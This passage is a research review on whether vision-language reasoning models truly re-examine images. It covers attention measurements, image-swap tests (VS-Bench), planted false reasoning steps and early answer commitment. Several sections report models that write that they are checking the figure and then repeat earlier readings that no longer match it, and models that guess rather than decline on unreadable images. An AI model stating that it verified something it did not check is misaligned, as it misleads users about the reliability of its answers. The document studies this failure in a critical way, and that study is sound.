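| Stretch of text | The growing description | First 250 tokens |
| Visual attention | Kept falling | Rose sharply at each insertion |

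Both groups averaged over layers in the same way, so that can't explain the difference, but the number of examples might. If attention to the image jumps briefly at a reflective statement, and that statement comes at a different place in each of 500 responses, averaging by position will flatten the jumps. A single example keeps them but may not be typical. The stretch of text measured could also matter, because a model that has written only 250 tokens has much less text to attend to besides the image than one that has written thousands.

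The models and tasks also differ. A geometry problem, unlike a general description of a photograph, gives a model a particular label to go back to. Training may also contribute, because Vision-R1 learned from long reasoning traces, which often contain sentences about looking back. Shi and colleagues' measurements support a temporary rise, because visual attention in a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also went up after an inserted statement. It therefore seems likely that a reflective statement can raise visual attention for a while in some reasoning models, and that Chu and colleagues' method would have missed a short rise.

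A short rise in attention to the image may not mean much, though, because words like "image" and "look" refer to the picture. The tokens of the inserted reflective statement might attend to it even if the reasoning that follows does not. To check, researchers would need to align many responses at the statement, exclude the statement itself, and compare attention to the image afterward with attention after a neutral sentence of the same length.

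Accuracy is a better measure of whether the insertions helped. Tian and colleagues tested both on WeMath, Geometry3k, MMStar and HallusionBench. The averages below include the models' ordinary scores on the same benchmarks.

| Model | No insertion | Focus prompt (text alone) | Visual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Vision-R1 | 50.4% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

The sentences alone raised accuracy by about 0.6 points in each model. The gain was largest on MMStar for VLAA-Thinker, at 1.4 points, and smallest on Geometry3k for the same model, where 0.1 points amounts to about one question in 900. Without a neutral sentence for comparison, it's unclear how much of these small gains came from the image, because a pause at the right moment may also help a model catch an error in its algebra.

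Visual replay helped about twice as much as the focus prompt, but it adds both an image and a new user turn, and the design cannot separate their effects. The gains are too small to support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that visual forgetting is "the fundamental cause" that holds back reasoning about images. Vision-R1 got about half of the questions wrong, and GPT-5 classified more than half of those errors as perceptual, so an improvement of just over one point leaves nearly all of the perceptual errors uncorrected.

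### When models write that they are checking

Jin and colleagues split each reasoning trace into ten segments with equal numbers of tokens and had GPT-4.1 mark whether each contained visual reflection, verbal reflection or both. Reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview wrote more of both kinds than non-reasoning models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Verbal reflection became more frequent until about the middle of the trace and then declined, while visual reflection was most frequent early and declined from there.

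They call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy" and treat it as a shortcoming. It resembles the attention curves but is a separate finding, because GPT-4.1 labelled the models' text without access to their attention. We would expect the same pattern from someone solving a geometry problem well, who reads the diagram first and then mostly checks calculations. It would be a fault only if the models stopped checking the image while their text still contained mistakes about it. That seems to happen fairly often. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of failures on logic puzzles, more than 80% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about visual information.

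Jin and colleagues' test with mosaics over crucial parts of the images gives better evidence of how meaningful the statements are. The models wrote more about checking but still seldom declined to answer, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the reflection is shallow. However, only the image had changed, so what the models wrote about checking must have depended on it to some extent. The models reacted to the missing information without drawing the right conclusion from it.

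Their training may explain part of this. If only correct final answers are rewarded, a model can earn a reward by guessing but not by refusing to answer. Such a model could identify a label as unreadable and guess anyway. Jin and colleagues also show an example in which OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons, zoomed in on the covered area, found it unreadable and declined to answer. o3 had the advantage of receiving new visual tokens from the region it was checking, but one example doesn't establish how often it declines in such cases.

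### What attention weights cannot show

Visual attention measures only how much a new token attends directly to the image. The token can also get visual information through the question or earlier reasoning, but this counts as attention to text, so a drop in visual attention doesn't always mean that the model is using the image less.

A high weight doesn't guarantee an effect either, because the visual token may contain little useful information, or later layers may not use what it contributes. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes cases of this in LLaVA-1.5, which was asked whether particular objects were present in photographs. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures, attention was concentrated on the right object, such as a chair, but the model still answered that there was no chair. Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly on questions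 about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, which don't require concentrating on one spot. Overall, the concentration of attention had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. These were short answers from an old model, but a long trace contains both kinds of question, and an attention curve doesn't distinguish between them.

Averaging attention over all heads can also hide a second look at the image. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, ten of which read labels in diagrams. If those ten raise their visual attention from 0.1 to 0.9 while the model checks a label, the average rises by only 0.008, and a slight decline in the other 990 would cancel the increase. Conversely, the average could rise even though no head reads the label, if many heads shift toward the image after the word "look".

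Some errors may have little to do with how much visual information the model receives. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on images that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. The correct colour could be read from the models' internal vectors in early layers, as clearly in models that answered wrongly as in those that answered correctly. The gap between the scores of the competing answers in the final layer predicted whether the answer was correct. In the wrong answers, what the models had learned about bananas outweighed the colour encoded from the image.

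Text that a model has just written might override visual evidence in the same way, though this experiment did not test long reasoning. If so, more attention to the image would help little. That would fit another result from Tian and colleagues, who found that rewarding a model during training simply for attending more to the image hardly changed its accuracy.

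## Swapping the image just before the model says it will check

Shi and colleagues tested whether changing the image changes a model's answer, which attention weights cannot show. Their test, VisualSwap, is the image swap used in the angle example, and its collection of 800 image pairs is called VS-Bench. They presented the work in July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### How the test works

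The pairs come from four existing benchmarks, 200 from each: MathVista, MathVerse, MMMU-Pro and MathVision (a set of competition problems). For each question, annotators identified the detail that decides the answer and used Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to change it. They revised each edited image until the question still made sense but had a different answer. In one pair, the "Burlywood" bar is the shortest in only one of the two charts. In another, a purple cube becomes cyan. Both images in a pair have the same resolution, so they produce the same number of visual tokens.

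The model first sees the edited image and writes its reasoning and answer. The researchers then replace that image with the benchmark's own and keep all of the model's text. They add a reflective statement that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again" and let the model continue.

After the swap, all that remains from the first image is the text the model generated from it. The model processes the whole sequence again from the start, so it computes new keys and values for both the visual tokens and its own earlier text. Its input is therefore the same as if it had misread the new image and written down the mistake.

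The main measure is the drop in accuracy, calculated as the model's accuracy when it sees the replacement image from the start minus its accuracy after the swap. A model that actually checked the image should have a drop close to zero.

### Thinking models, instruct models and size

Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest thinking model in the test, and from 81.1% to 61.3% for its instruct counterpart. All 15 models lost accuracy, and the thinking model lost more in every family.

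| Model family | Instruct: from the start → after the swap | Thinking: from the start → after the swap | Thinking drop ÷ instruct drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 81.1% → 26.6% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% | 2.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% | 1.8 |
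| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OpenVLThinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% | 50.4% → 28.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% | 56.8% → 27.5% | 1.5 |

Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly 3×" more vulnerable. That fits the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs, but the ratio is below two for all the other pairs. Thinking models also start with higher accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further. Kimi's thinking model lost more accuracy than its instruct model but still gave more correct answers after the swap. The ERNIE comparison is doubtful because the download link for the "Instruct" model leads to a base model, which hasn't had the usual instruction training.

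The claim that scale does not help is right for the Qwen3-VL thinking models. Their accuracy after the swap was 36.6% at both 8 and 32 billion parameters and 34.1% at 235 billion, so the drop grew with size mostly because the starting accuracy did. The instruct models' accuracy after the swap rose from 46.6% at 8 billion parameters to about 61% at 32 and 235 billion, though their drop shrank by only a few points. The 30B-A3B models, which use only 3 billion parameters for each token, did worse than the 32B models in both the thinking and instruct versions.

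*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on VS-Bench with 16 open models, kept only the pairs on which a model answered both images correctly when it saw them separately. After a swap and a reflective statement, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in 15.8% of cases and the 32B version in 31.8%. The 8B and 32B instruct versions did so in 49.5% and 59.0%. The larger model updated more often in both groups here. However, these runs stopped after 256 tokens, which is more than enough to repeat an old answer but may not be enough to start the problem over. The figures therefore probably understate how often models would have updated, especially thinking models.

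### Ruling out simpler explanations

Harder replacement images can't explain the drops, since models did about as well on them as on the first images when they saw the two sets separately. The table that reports this almost certainly has its column headings reversed, and the reported drops are correct. It lists the 235B thinking model's accuracy as 88.8% on the first images and 84.4% on the replacements, which would make the drop 50 points instead of 55. But another table lists 675 correct answers out of 800 on the first images, which is 84.4%, and its counts for the three other models also suggest that the headings are reversed.

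The differences are also easy for people to see. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the decisive difference every time. Shi and colleagues then made the change even easier to notice by swapping in an unrelated image. A second model judged whether each response acknowledged the change and either revised its answer or declined to give one. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking did so in only 35.6% of cases, the 8B thinking model in 53.1%, and the instruct models in about 70%. Difficulty seeing small details can't explain these results, though a model might register a change of image and not mention it.

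The wording of the reflective statement hardly affects the results. Across ten versions, from a promise to "zoom in mentally" to a remark about double-checking the input, the four models in this test had average accuracies between 36.5% and 59.1%. The paper's table gives standard deviations of 3.1 to 4.9 points, although its text gives 1.1 or less. Even 4.9 points is small compared with a drop of 55 points.

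Fan and colleagues replaced the reflective statement with "Let me continue the reasoning". The rate of new answers changed by less than one percentage point in each of four Qwen3-VL models. In the 8B thinking model, it was 15.8% with the reflective statement and 16.4% with the replacement. The models did sometimes use the new image, but this is the most direct evidence so far that saying they will check has almost no effect on how often they do.

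#### Reflective statements the models wrote themselves

An inserted sentence could still be a poor substitute for one the model generated itself. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for responses that already contained a reflective phrase and swapped the image at that point. For responses without one, they used the standard insertion.

| Model | Standard insertion | Swap at the model's own reflective phrase |
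|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 34.1% | 35.3% |

The thinking models were about as accurate as they were with the inserted sentence, and the instruct models were less accurate, so the inserted sentence does not cause the failures. The instruct models' natural reflection isn't necessarily worse, because words such as "wait" counted as reflective phrases even when the model went on to check its algebra rather than the image.

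#### How much of the old reasoning stays

The researchers also varied how much of the old reasoning they kept. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% with none of it and averaged 67.5% with the first quarter, 40.8% with three quarters, and 34.1% with all of it. The instruct version lost much less at each stage, averaging 76.5% with the first quarter.

For the thinking model, the first quarter of the text did more damage than any later quarter. This may be because models usually read the figure's labels and quantities early, and everything afterward builds on those readings. Dilution would also roughly explain it, because the image's share of the tokens falls fastest at the start. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because shortening the text also removed false statements about the new image.

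#### Whether the first answer was right

A model might also fail after the swap because it never understood the problem, so these figures cover only questions it answered correctly on the first image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 675 questions correctly at first and got 447 of them, or 66%, wrong after the swap. The 8B thinking model got 62% wrong. The instruct models got 45% wrong at 8B and 33% at 235B, so they gave the right new answer most of the time. Shi and colleagues write that most initially correct examples become incorrect, but this is true only of the thinking models.

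When a model was wrong on both images, the researchers checked by hand whether it had repeated its mistake. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking did so in 72 of 80 cases and its instruct counterpart in 48 of 92. This suggests that the thinking model was copying its earlier conclusion, because a model that worked through the new figure and got it wrong would more often have made a different mistake.

### When the user asks

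Shi and colleagues then moved the request out of the model's response. They ended the response after the old reasoning and added a new user turn: "Check the image again and re-examine." The new image stayed before the question.

| Condition | 8B Instruct | 8B Thinking | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image from the start | 69.1% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 88.8% |
| Reflective statement in the response | 46.6% | 36.6% | 61.3% | 34.1% |
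| Unusual but meaningful alert in the response | 48.4% | 43.3% | 63.1% | 47.8% |
| Random characters in the response | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Empty user turn | 48.6% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| User re-examination request | 58.2% | 67.5% | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The user request raised the 235B thinking model from 34.1% to 85.4%, almost its score without any old reasoning. The three middle conditions tested possible reasons for this. The request might have helped because it is statistically surprising and so breaks the flow of the text, or because the special tokens marking a new turn redirect the model. An empty user turn made little difference, and random characters left the models unable to produce sensible output.

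The alert, which read in part "Image hash mismatch. Manual re-inspection mandated," helped the thinking models by 7 and 14 points. Shi and colleagues treat this as a test of unusual wording, but the alert also correctly indicated that something was wrong with the image, and the gain may have come from that information.

They conclude that a user request works because it combines a new turn with meaningful content. The data fit this, but the experiment didn't include a meaningful user turn unrelated to the image, such as "Check your arithmetic". Without one, we can't tell whether the model responded to the request to look or just to a sign that the user wanted it to reconsider the problem.

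#### Whether the old reasoning was still there

Thinking models raise a more serious doubt, because some chat templates remove old thinking text. A chat template is software that converts a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a model receives. Qwen's documentation page *核心概念* ("core concepts") says that thinking text belongs only in the final round of a conversation, except when the model is using tools over several steps. Qwen's *Multi-turn conversations*, a guide that covers Qwen3-VL, also tells developers to keep a thinking model's answers from earlier turns and leave out its reasoning. The template for Qwen3, the related family of text models, does this automatically. It finds the latest ordinary user message and deletes the thinking text from every response before it, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025).

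A user's request to look again is such a message. If the experiment used a template like this, the template would have deleted the long passage that gave the angle as 60° when the request was added, leaving only the short final answer. The model would then have solved the problem almost from scratch, so its near-complete recovery would be little evidence that it matters who makes the request.

Shi and colleagues state that they used official chat templates and that the old reasoning remained in the context, and their outline of the input shows it there. These statements conflict if the Qwen3-VL template treats thinking text as the Qwen3 template does, unless the researchers bypassed that step. Their project page again describes the two contexts as identical, but it doesn't include the prompts as the models received them, which would show whether the old reasoning remained.

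The attention measurements add to the doubt. If the contexts were identical, visual attention in the 100 tokens before the user request should have been about the same as in the 100 tokens before the reflective statement. The two figures differed by less than 10% in every layer reported for the instruct models, but for the thinking models, attention was 28% to 55% lower before the request. This gap suggests that the measurements covered different text in the two conditions. It doesn't prove that a template removed the thinking text, since a shorter context would tend to raise visual attention.

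The instruct models don't have this problem because they have no separate thinking text to delete. The user request raised their accuracy by 12 points at 8B and 17 points at 235B, which are the safest estimates of the request's own effect. The empty user turn doesn't resolve the problem for the thinking models, because the researchers describe it as markers inserted into the response, and these might not cause the template to delete the thinking text.

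#### Other evidence on new user turns

Fan and colleagues found less benefit from a new turn. When the user asked the question again with the new image present, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gave the new answer in 44.9% of cases, compared with 49.5% when it continued its own response. For the 32B instruct model, the figures were 60.0% and 59.0%. The question sets differed slightly, and repeating a question doesn't tell the model to look again. But even telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer "using only the current image" produced no reliable gain.

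When the user asked again, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in only 22.6% of cases, which seems to contradict the 67.5% that Shi and colleagues report. However, it repeated its old answer in only 7.0% of cases. It gave neither answer in the remaining 70%, most likely because many responses ran out of tokens before reaching one. This experiment also used each model's own chat template, so the same uncertainty about deleted reasoning applies.

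Newer open models did much better when the user asked again. Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking switched off, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B both gave the new answer in 88.0% of cases. The study doesn't show whether newer thinking models have improved as much, because the only thinking models it tested were Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL.

Shi and colleagues did not run the main test on any closed commercial model. They instead gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview a user request, and its accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 88.5% without any earlier reasoning. Google's interface returned only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the new image arrived together with the request. Both differences would make the task easier than it was for the open models.

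### What the attention figures explain

Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of visual attention. Across 100 cases, they averaged visual attention over the 100 tokens before and after each kind of request, in four middle layers per model. The selected figures below appear to be percentages of total attention rather than fractions, since some exceed one.

| Model and layer | Reflective statement: before → after | User request: before → after |
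|---|---|---|
| 8B Thinking, layer 18 | 2.27 → 3.92 | 1.46 → 4.71 |
| 8B Thinking, layer 21 | 2.54 → 4.98 | 1.80 → 6.49 |
| 235B Thinking, layer 55 | 1.35 → 2.41 | 0.65 → 2.85 |
| 235B Thinking, layer 57 | 0.81 → 1.20 | 0.50 → 1.21 |
| 235B Instruct, layer 55 | 1.42 → 2.64 | 1.34 → 3.99 |

In these rows, visual attention rose by between 48% and 96% after reflective statements, although the paper calls their effect "negligible". It rose more after user requests. The paper compares the sizes of the increases, and in layer 55 of the 235B thinking model the increase was twice as large after a user request as after a reflective statement. But much of that difference arises because attention started lower before the user request. It ended only 18% higher.

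In layer 57 of the same model, visual attention ended at almost the same level in both conditions, yet accuracy was 34.1% in one and 85.4% in the other. Across all the reported layers, attention in the instruct models ended 29% to 58% higher after a user request than after a reflective statement. In the thinking models it ended only 1% to 30% higher, yet they gained far more accuracy. Other layers might show a closer match between attention and accuracy, and an average over heads can hide the few heads that read the label. Still, these figures don't support the idea that the amount of visual attention determines whether the model uses the new image.

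It is also unclear whether higher visual attention leads the model to start over or results from the decision to start over. A model that starts a new response to a user often begins by describing the figure, which requires attending to it.

#### Doubling the attention

To test whether attention plays a causal role, the researchers doubled the attention weights on all visual tokens, in every layer and head, while the model continued after the reflective statement. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved from 36.6% to 54.8%, and the instruct version from 46.6% to 54.5%.

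This is better evidence than the measurements because only the weights changed. It shows that the new image's visual tokens held usable information and that giving them more weight made the model use that information more often. The thinking model regained nearly half of what it had lost.

The gain from amplifying attention to the image doesn't establish that low attention was the original fault. If the old text and the new image compete to determine the answer, strengthening the image will help regardless of why the text was too strong. The size of the effect also suggests another cause. Doubling attention to the image would take the 8B thinking model from about 5% to about 10% in layer 21, well above the 6.5% it reached after a user request. Yet the user request produced higher accuracy, 67.5% against 54.8%. Part of that gap may be due to the deletion of thinking text, which would itself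 mean that the old text matters more than the amount of attention on the image. The researchers tried amplification only on the two 8B models and describe it as a proof of concept.

### Taking the old reasoning away

Fan and colleagues instead deleted parts of the old reasoning text before the model continued. They measured how often it gave the old answer or the new one, and averaged the results over 16 models.

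| What they deleted from the old reasoning | Gave the new answer | Gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 78.8% |
| Other sentences, to match the length of the evidence | 15.8% | 77.1% |
| Evidence for the old answer | 59.5% | 14.6% |

Evidence here means sentences with observations, quantities or deductions. Deleting these sentences had a large effect, while deleting other text had almost none. This is evidence against dilution and suggests that the models trust their own text too much. Deleting only the stated final answer also had little effect on which answer the models preferred. When the researchers kept every evidence sentence but reversed their order, new answers became 6 points more common, so the models may depend partly on how the sentences connect as an argument.

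A sentence counted as evidence if it contained a number or a common word such as "line", "left", "so" or "answer". Nearly every sentence in a geometry solution does, so there may have been too little other text to delete for a fair comparison at equal length. The results also seem inconsistent between experiments. Deleting evidence lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's rate of old answers by 73 percentage points, but elsewhere in the paper the rate before any deletion is only 27.6%, in what seems to be the same setup. The differences within an experiment are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

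A model's old reasoning can still influence it after it has corrected itself. In cases where a model had switched to the new answer, the researchers deleted its new observations from the text and had it continue with the new image still in view. The share of old answers rose from 9.8% to 69.0%. Without the old reasoning in the context, the same deletion raised the share only from 1.3% to 7.2%. The models seem to have relied on what they had just written about the new image. Without it, they returned to the older text more often than to the image.

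Finally, the researchers blocked access to the old reasoning without deleting it. They added a user turn asking for an answer from the current image alone, and set all attention to the old reasoning to zero from that turn onward. In five Qwen models, new answers rose from 35.3% to 53.6% and old answers fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when the block covered only the response and not the user's request, old answers became much rarer but new ones did not become more common. The request's tokens had already attended to the old reasoning and could pass on its content.

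The models could solve all of these problems from scratch, so without access to the old reasoning they should have scored close to 100%. Instead, 43% of responses gave neither answer. The 256-token limit and an instruction to be concise probably caused many of those.

### Is it wrong for the model to trust its earlier reading?

The main objection to VisualSwap is that images don't change in ordinary use. Throughout training, a model's earlier description and the image in its context came from the same picture, so training encouraged it to treat the two as consistent. A careful reading of the image at the start may even be more reliable than a quick check at the end. On this view, it is sensible for the model to rely on its earlier description, and the researchers have tricked it by swapping the image.

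This is a fair point about how often the failure would matter in practice, but it is weaker as an objection to the test. In the test, the model has only one image and a text that misdescribes it, which is also what it has after an ordinary misreading. A check that can't correct the text in the test is unlikely to correct an ordinary misreading. If anything, the swapped details should be easier to catch, since models usually read them correctly when they see the image alone, whereas the details that models misread on their own tend to be hard to see.

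Trust in the earlier reading doesn't justify the observed rates either. Suppose a first look and a second, independent look are each right 95% of the time. If they disagree, neither deserves more trust than the other, and a sensible model would keep its first reading about half the time or point out the conflict. In the failures that Shi and colleagues print, the models instead repeat the old bar lengths, or the purple cube that is no longer there, as if they had just seen them. The results with unrelated images are even harder to defend as sensible trust, because a careful reading of a geometry diagram could not have come from a picture of something else.

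The recovery after a user request fits either view. A model that ignores the image might need an outside prompt to go back to it. But a model that reasonably relies on its notes should also look harder when a user seems to doubt them, because the user's doubt, unlike the model's own "let me check", is new information.

The best evidence against the objection comes from errors that arise without a swap. Fan and colleagues collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models got wrong on the unaltered benchmark images. They then asked the models to look again, either with the mistaken reasoning in context or without it.

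| Model | Corrected with the old reasoning | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Keeping the old reasoning lowered the correction rate by 18 to 19 points for the instruct models and by 25 to 26 for the thinking models. Nobody had changed the images, so relying on the earlier text was a mistake in these cases, and the thinking models again made it more often. Without the old reasoning, the models corrected a surprisingly high share of the questions they had just failed, which suggests that many of the first errors were slips that a fresh attempt would often avoid. The experiment also counted errors of every kind, so an unknown share had nothing to do with the image. For example, a model that subtracts wrongly and then repeats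 the result is also relying on its own faulty text, but looking at the figure again would not have helped.

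## False statements planted in the reasoning, and answers fixed early

An image swap leaves a model with a complete argument that no longer fits the picture, but much less text than that can mislead a model. Some researchers have planted a single false detail in otherwise correct reasoning, or a false statement at its start, to see whether the model would use the image to correct it. Others have left the reasoning unchanged and measured how early the model settles on its final answer.

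### One false detail in a correct argument

Zhu and colleagues worked with video, which a model receives as a series of images. Their procedure, the LogicGraph Perturbation Protocol, starts with questions about short clips of everyday actions, such as what a person will probably do next. From 590 questions they kept 100 for which the model's written reasoning agreed with both its final answer and the correct one. GPT-4o divided the reasoning into steps and listed the entities in each step (such as people and objects), their attributes, and the relations between them. It then suggested false but plausible replacements for one of these entities, attributes, or relations.

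To choose among the replacements, the researchers used the probabilities of the model they were about to test. They scored each candidate by averaging two log-probabilities and kept the one with the highest score:

score = ½ · (log-probability of the replacement words + log-probability of the whole sentence)

Each model received an error it might easily have written itself. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means two models could get different errors about the same clip.

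The model then continued the altered reasoning with the video still in its context, and a second language model sorted the continuation into one of four categories. Suppose that a clip shows someone taking a towel from a shelf, but the altered step says "blanket". The model might go on in any of these ways:

| Outcome | What the model does | Possible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Accepts the false detail, invents support for it, or wavers | "With the blanket in hand, the person will probably lie down." |
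| Passive reflection | Describes the clip correctly and never mentions the false detail | "The person has a towel and will probably dry their hands." |
| Explicit reflection | Rejects the false detail because of what the video shows | "The earlier step mentions a blanket, but this is a towel." |
| Collapse | Produces repetition or nonsense | "The person the person the person" |

The model visibly compares its text with the video only in explicit reflection. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and explicit reflection never exceeded 7% in any of them, across three kinds of error and three positions in the reasoning. Contamination was above 60% in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, error and position. The three models trained for reasoning (two versions of Keye, and LongVILA-R1) did no better than InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasoned only because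 they were prompted to.

False entities did the most damage:

| Model | Accuracy: error in step 1 → step 3 | Contamination: step 1 → step 3 | Explicit reflection: step 1 → step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-Preview-8B | 36% → 44% | 90% → 82% | 3% → 2% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | 50% → 53% | 92% → 85% | 1% → 2% |
| LongVILA-R1-7B | 41% → 71% | 82% → 85% | 2% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 42% → 66% | 76% → 83% | 2% → 5% |
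| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% → 48% | 79% → 86% | 0% → 2% |

Accuracy was higher when the error came later. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the correct text that had accumulated before the error, because the models did worst when the error was in the first step and they had only the video to check it against. The results for false entities support this explanation: contamination rose in three of the five models while their accuracy improved, whereas it should have fallen if the models had been checking the video more carefully in later steps. For false relations, contamination fell in all five models, so better checking may have contributed, although explicit reflection stayed at 4% or less. Another reason for the higher accuracy is that a late error has less reasoning after it to affect.

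The table also shows that contaminated reasoning often led to a correct answer. With a false entity in the first step, Keye-1.5-8B answered half of the questions correctly, but only 8% of its responses fell into the two reflection categories. Zhu and colleagues write that most correct answers came from passive reflection, but that can't be true here unless they scored accuracy more leniently than behaviour across the three attempts at each question. Some false details probably didn't affect the answer; for example, a person can put something back on a shelf whether it is a towel or a blanket.

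The sorting was also strict. The second model, Qwen2.5-72B, followed instructions to count any hesitation between the true and false details as contamination. A response that included "is that a towel or a blanket?" and settled on the towel would therefore count as contaminated, though a real check might produce the same text. The researchers don't report comparing the model's labels with human ones. With only 100 clips, a measured rate of 7% is also compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Even so, these problems are unlikely to hide frequent explicit correction, which is easy to recognize in a text.

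#### The false word once instead of twice

Zhu and colleagues suspected that repeating an error strengthens it, so they took the cases in which the false word appeared exactly twice and removed one mention. Contamination fell slightly in most models, passive reflection rose, and explicit reflection hardly changed. Judging by the percentages, though, each group had only 11 to 27 clips. The largest change in contamination was six clips out of 27, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the others were three clips or fewer. These differences are too small to establish that repetition matters.

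Contamination was still between 84% and 100% when the false entity was mentioned only once, in the first step. This suggests that the cause is not dilution but that the model relies too heavily on its own text.

These models had not been asked to check anything. In a further test, the researchers told two of them to form a hypothesis and verify it against the visual evidence in a marked passage before answering. In Keye-Preview-8B, the rate of explicit reflection rose from 3% to 9% when the false entity was in the first step, and fell from 1% to 0% when it was in the second. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from zero to 3% and 5%, respectively. Accuracy changed by at most four points. A written check had little effect unless the model also received the relevant video frames again.

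### What "but I think" does to a false opening

A different phrase had a much larger effect in an experiment by Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They tested five reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using simple questions about things like counting and whether one object is above another. They began the model's reasoning with a sentence restating the question and another giving a wrong answer as if it came from the image, such as "The image provided displays that there are five chairs," and then let the model continue.

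Accuracy fell substantially, and in two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option dropped almost to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost accuracy, so the models could evidently still find the right answer. By contrast, the promise to check the figure had made no difference in the swap experiments of Fan and colleagues.

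Zhao and colleagues also tried openings that gave the correct answer. These raised accuracy, and adding "but I think" removed part of the gain. They conclude that the models follow whatever the text makes salient without really judging whether to trust it. But the results would also fit a model that set the opening aside and answered from the image. Such a model would score about the same as it does with no opening, so the phrase would raise accuracy after a false opening and lower it after a true one, as they found. The experiment does show that the phrase weakens the effect of true and false statements alike, so it doesn't make the model compare the statement with the image.

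"But I think" works better than "let me check", probably because "but" has to introduce a disagreement. After "let me check the figure again", a confirmation is as natural as a correction, and the earlier text makes confirmation more likely. The tests also differ in how much earlier text the model has to contradict, since a false opening is only two sentences long, while a swapped image leaves a full solution in place.

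Models seem to have more trouble ignoring false text in their own reasoning than in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a mix of questions, some with true or false captions and some with true or false openings to the reasoning. The trained model became nearly as accurate with false captions as without them, but improved less with false openings. The researchers suggest that models have a strong tendency to continue reasoning that has already begun, but can treat a caption as optional. This agrees with the finding that a user's request to re-examine the image worked better than a reflective statement.

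Four commercial models were more robust: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the most robust. The researchers could not write directly into these models' reasoning, so they used the prompt to tell the models to start from the false opening, which may be easier to resist. The commercial models still made mistakes. For example, one was given a caption that mentioned a bucket and reinterpreted a cooler in the picture as the bucket.

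### Answers fixed early

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the error. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues instead tracked how answers develop without planted errors, in 12 instruct and 6 thinking models from the Qwen-VL and InternVL families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MathVerse and two science benchmarks, reasoning in at most five short steps.

After each step, the researchers cut the text off, added "Answer:" and read the probability that the model gave to each option letter as the next token. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the probabilities for A to D are 0.30, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, the model's confidence in A is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. They took the same measurement before the first step, so each response yields a curve from the model's immediate answer to its final one.

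Confidence in the correct option rose during the reasoning when the final answer was right and fell when it was wrong, while confidence in the wrong final answer stayed high or grew. This is partly a result of the method, because sorting responses by their final answers guarantees that the confidence curves end up apart. But the curves separated within the first steps, and later steps mostly strengthened the answer that was already ahead.

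The researchers also removed the limit on the number of steps and recorded the step after which each model's answer no longer changed. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the median for correct answers was step zero, meaning that at least half were fixed before any reasoning. The thinking version's correct answers were fixed at a median of step six, but its wrong answers were fixed at a median of step one, so in about half of its failures, the reasoning after the first step did not change the wrong answer.

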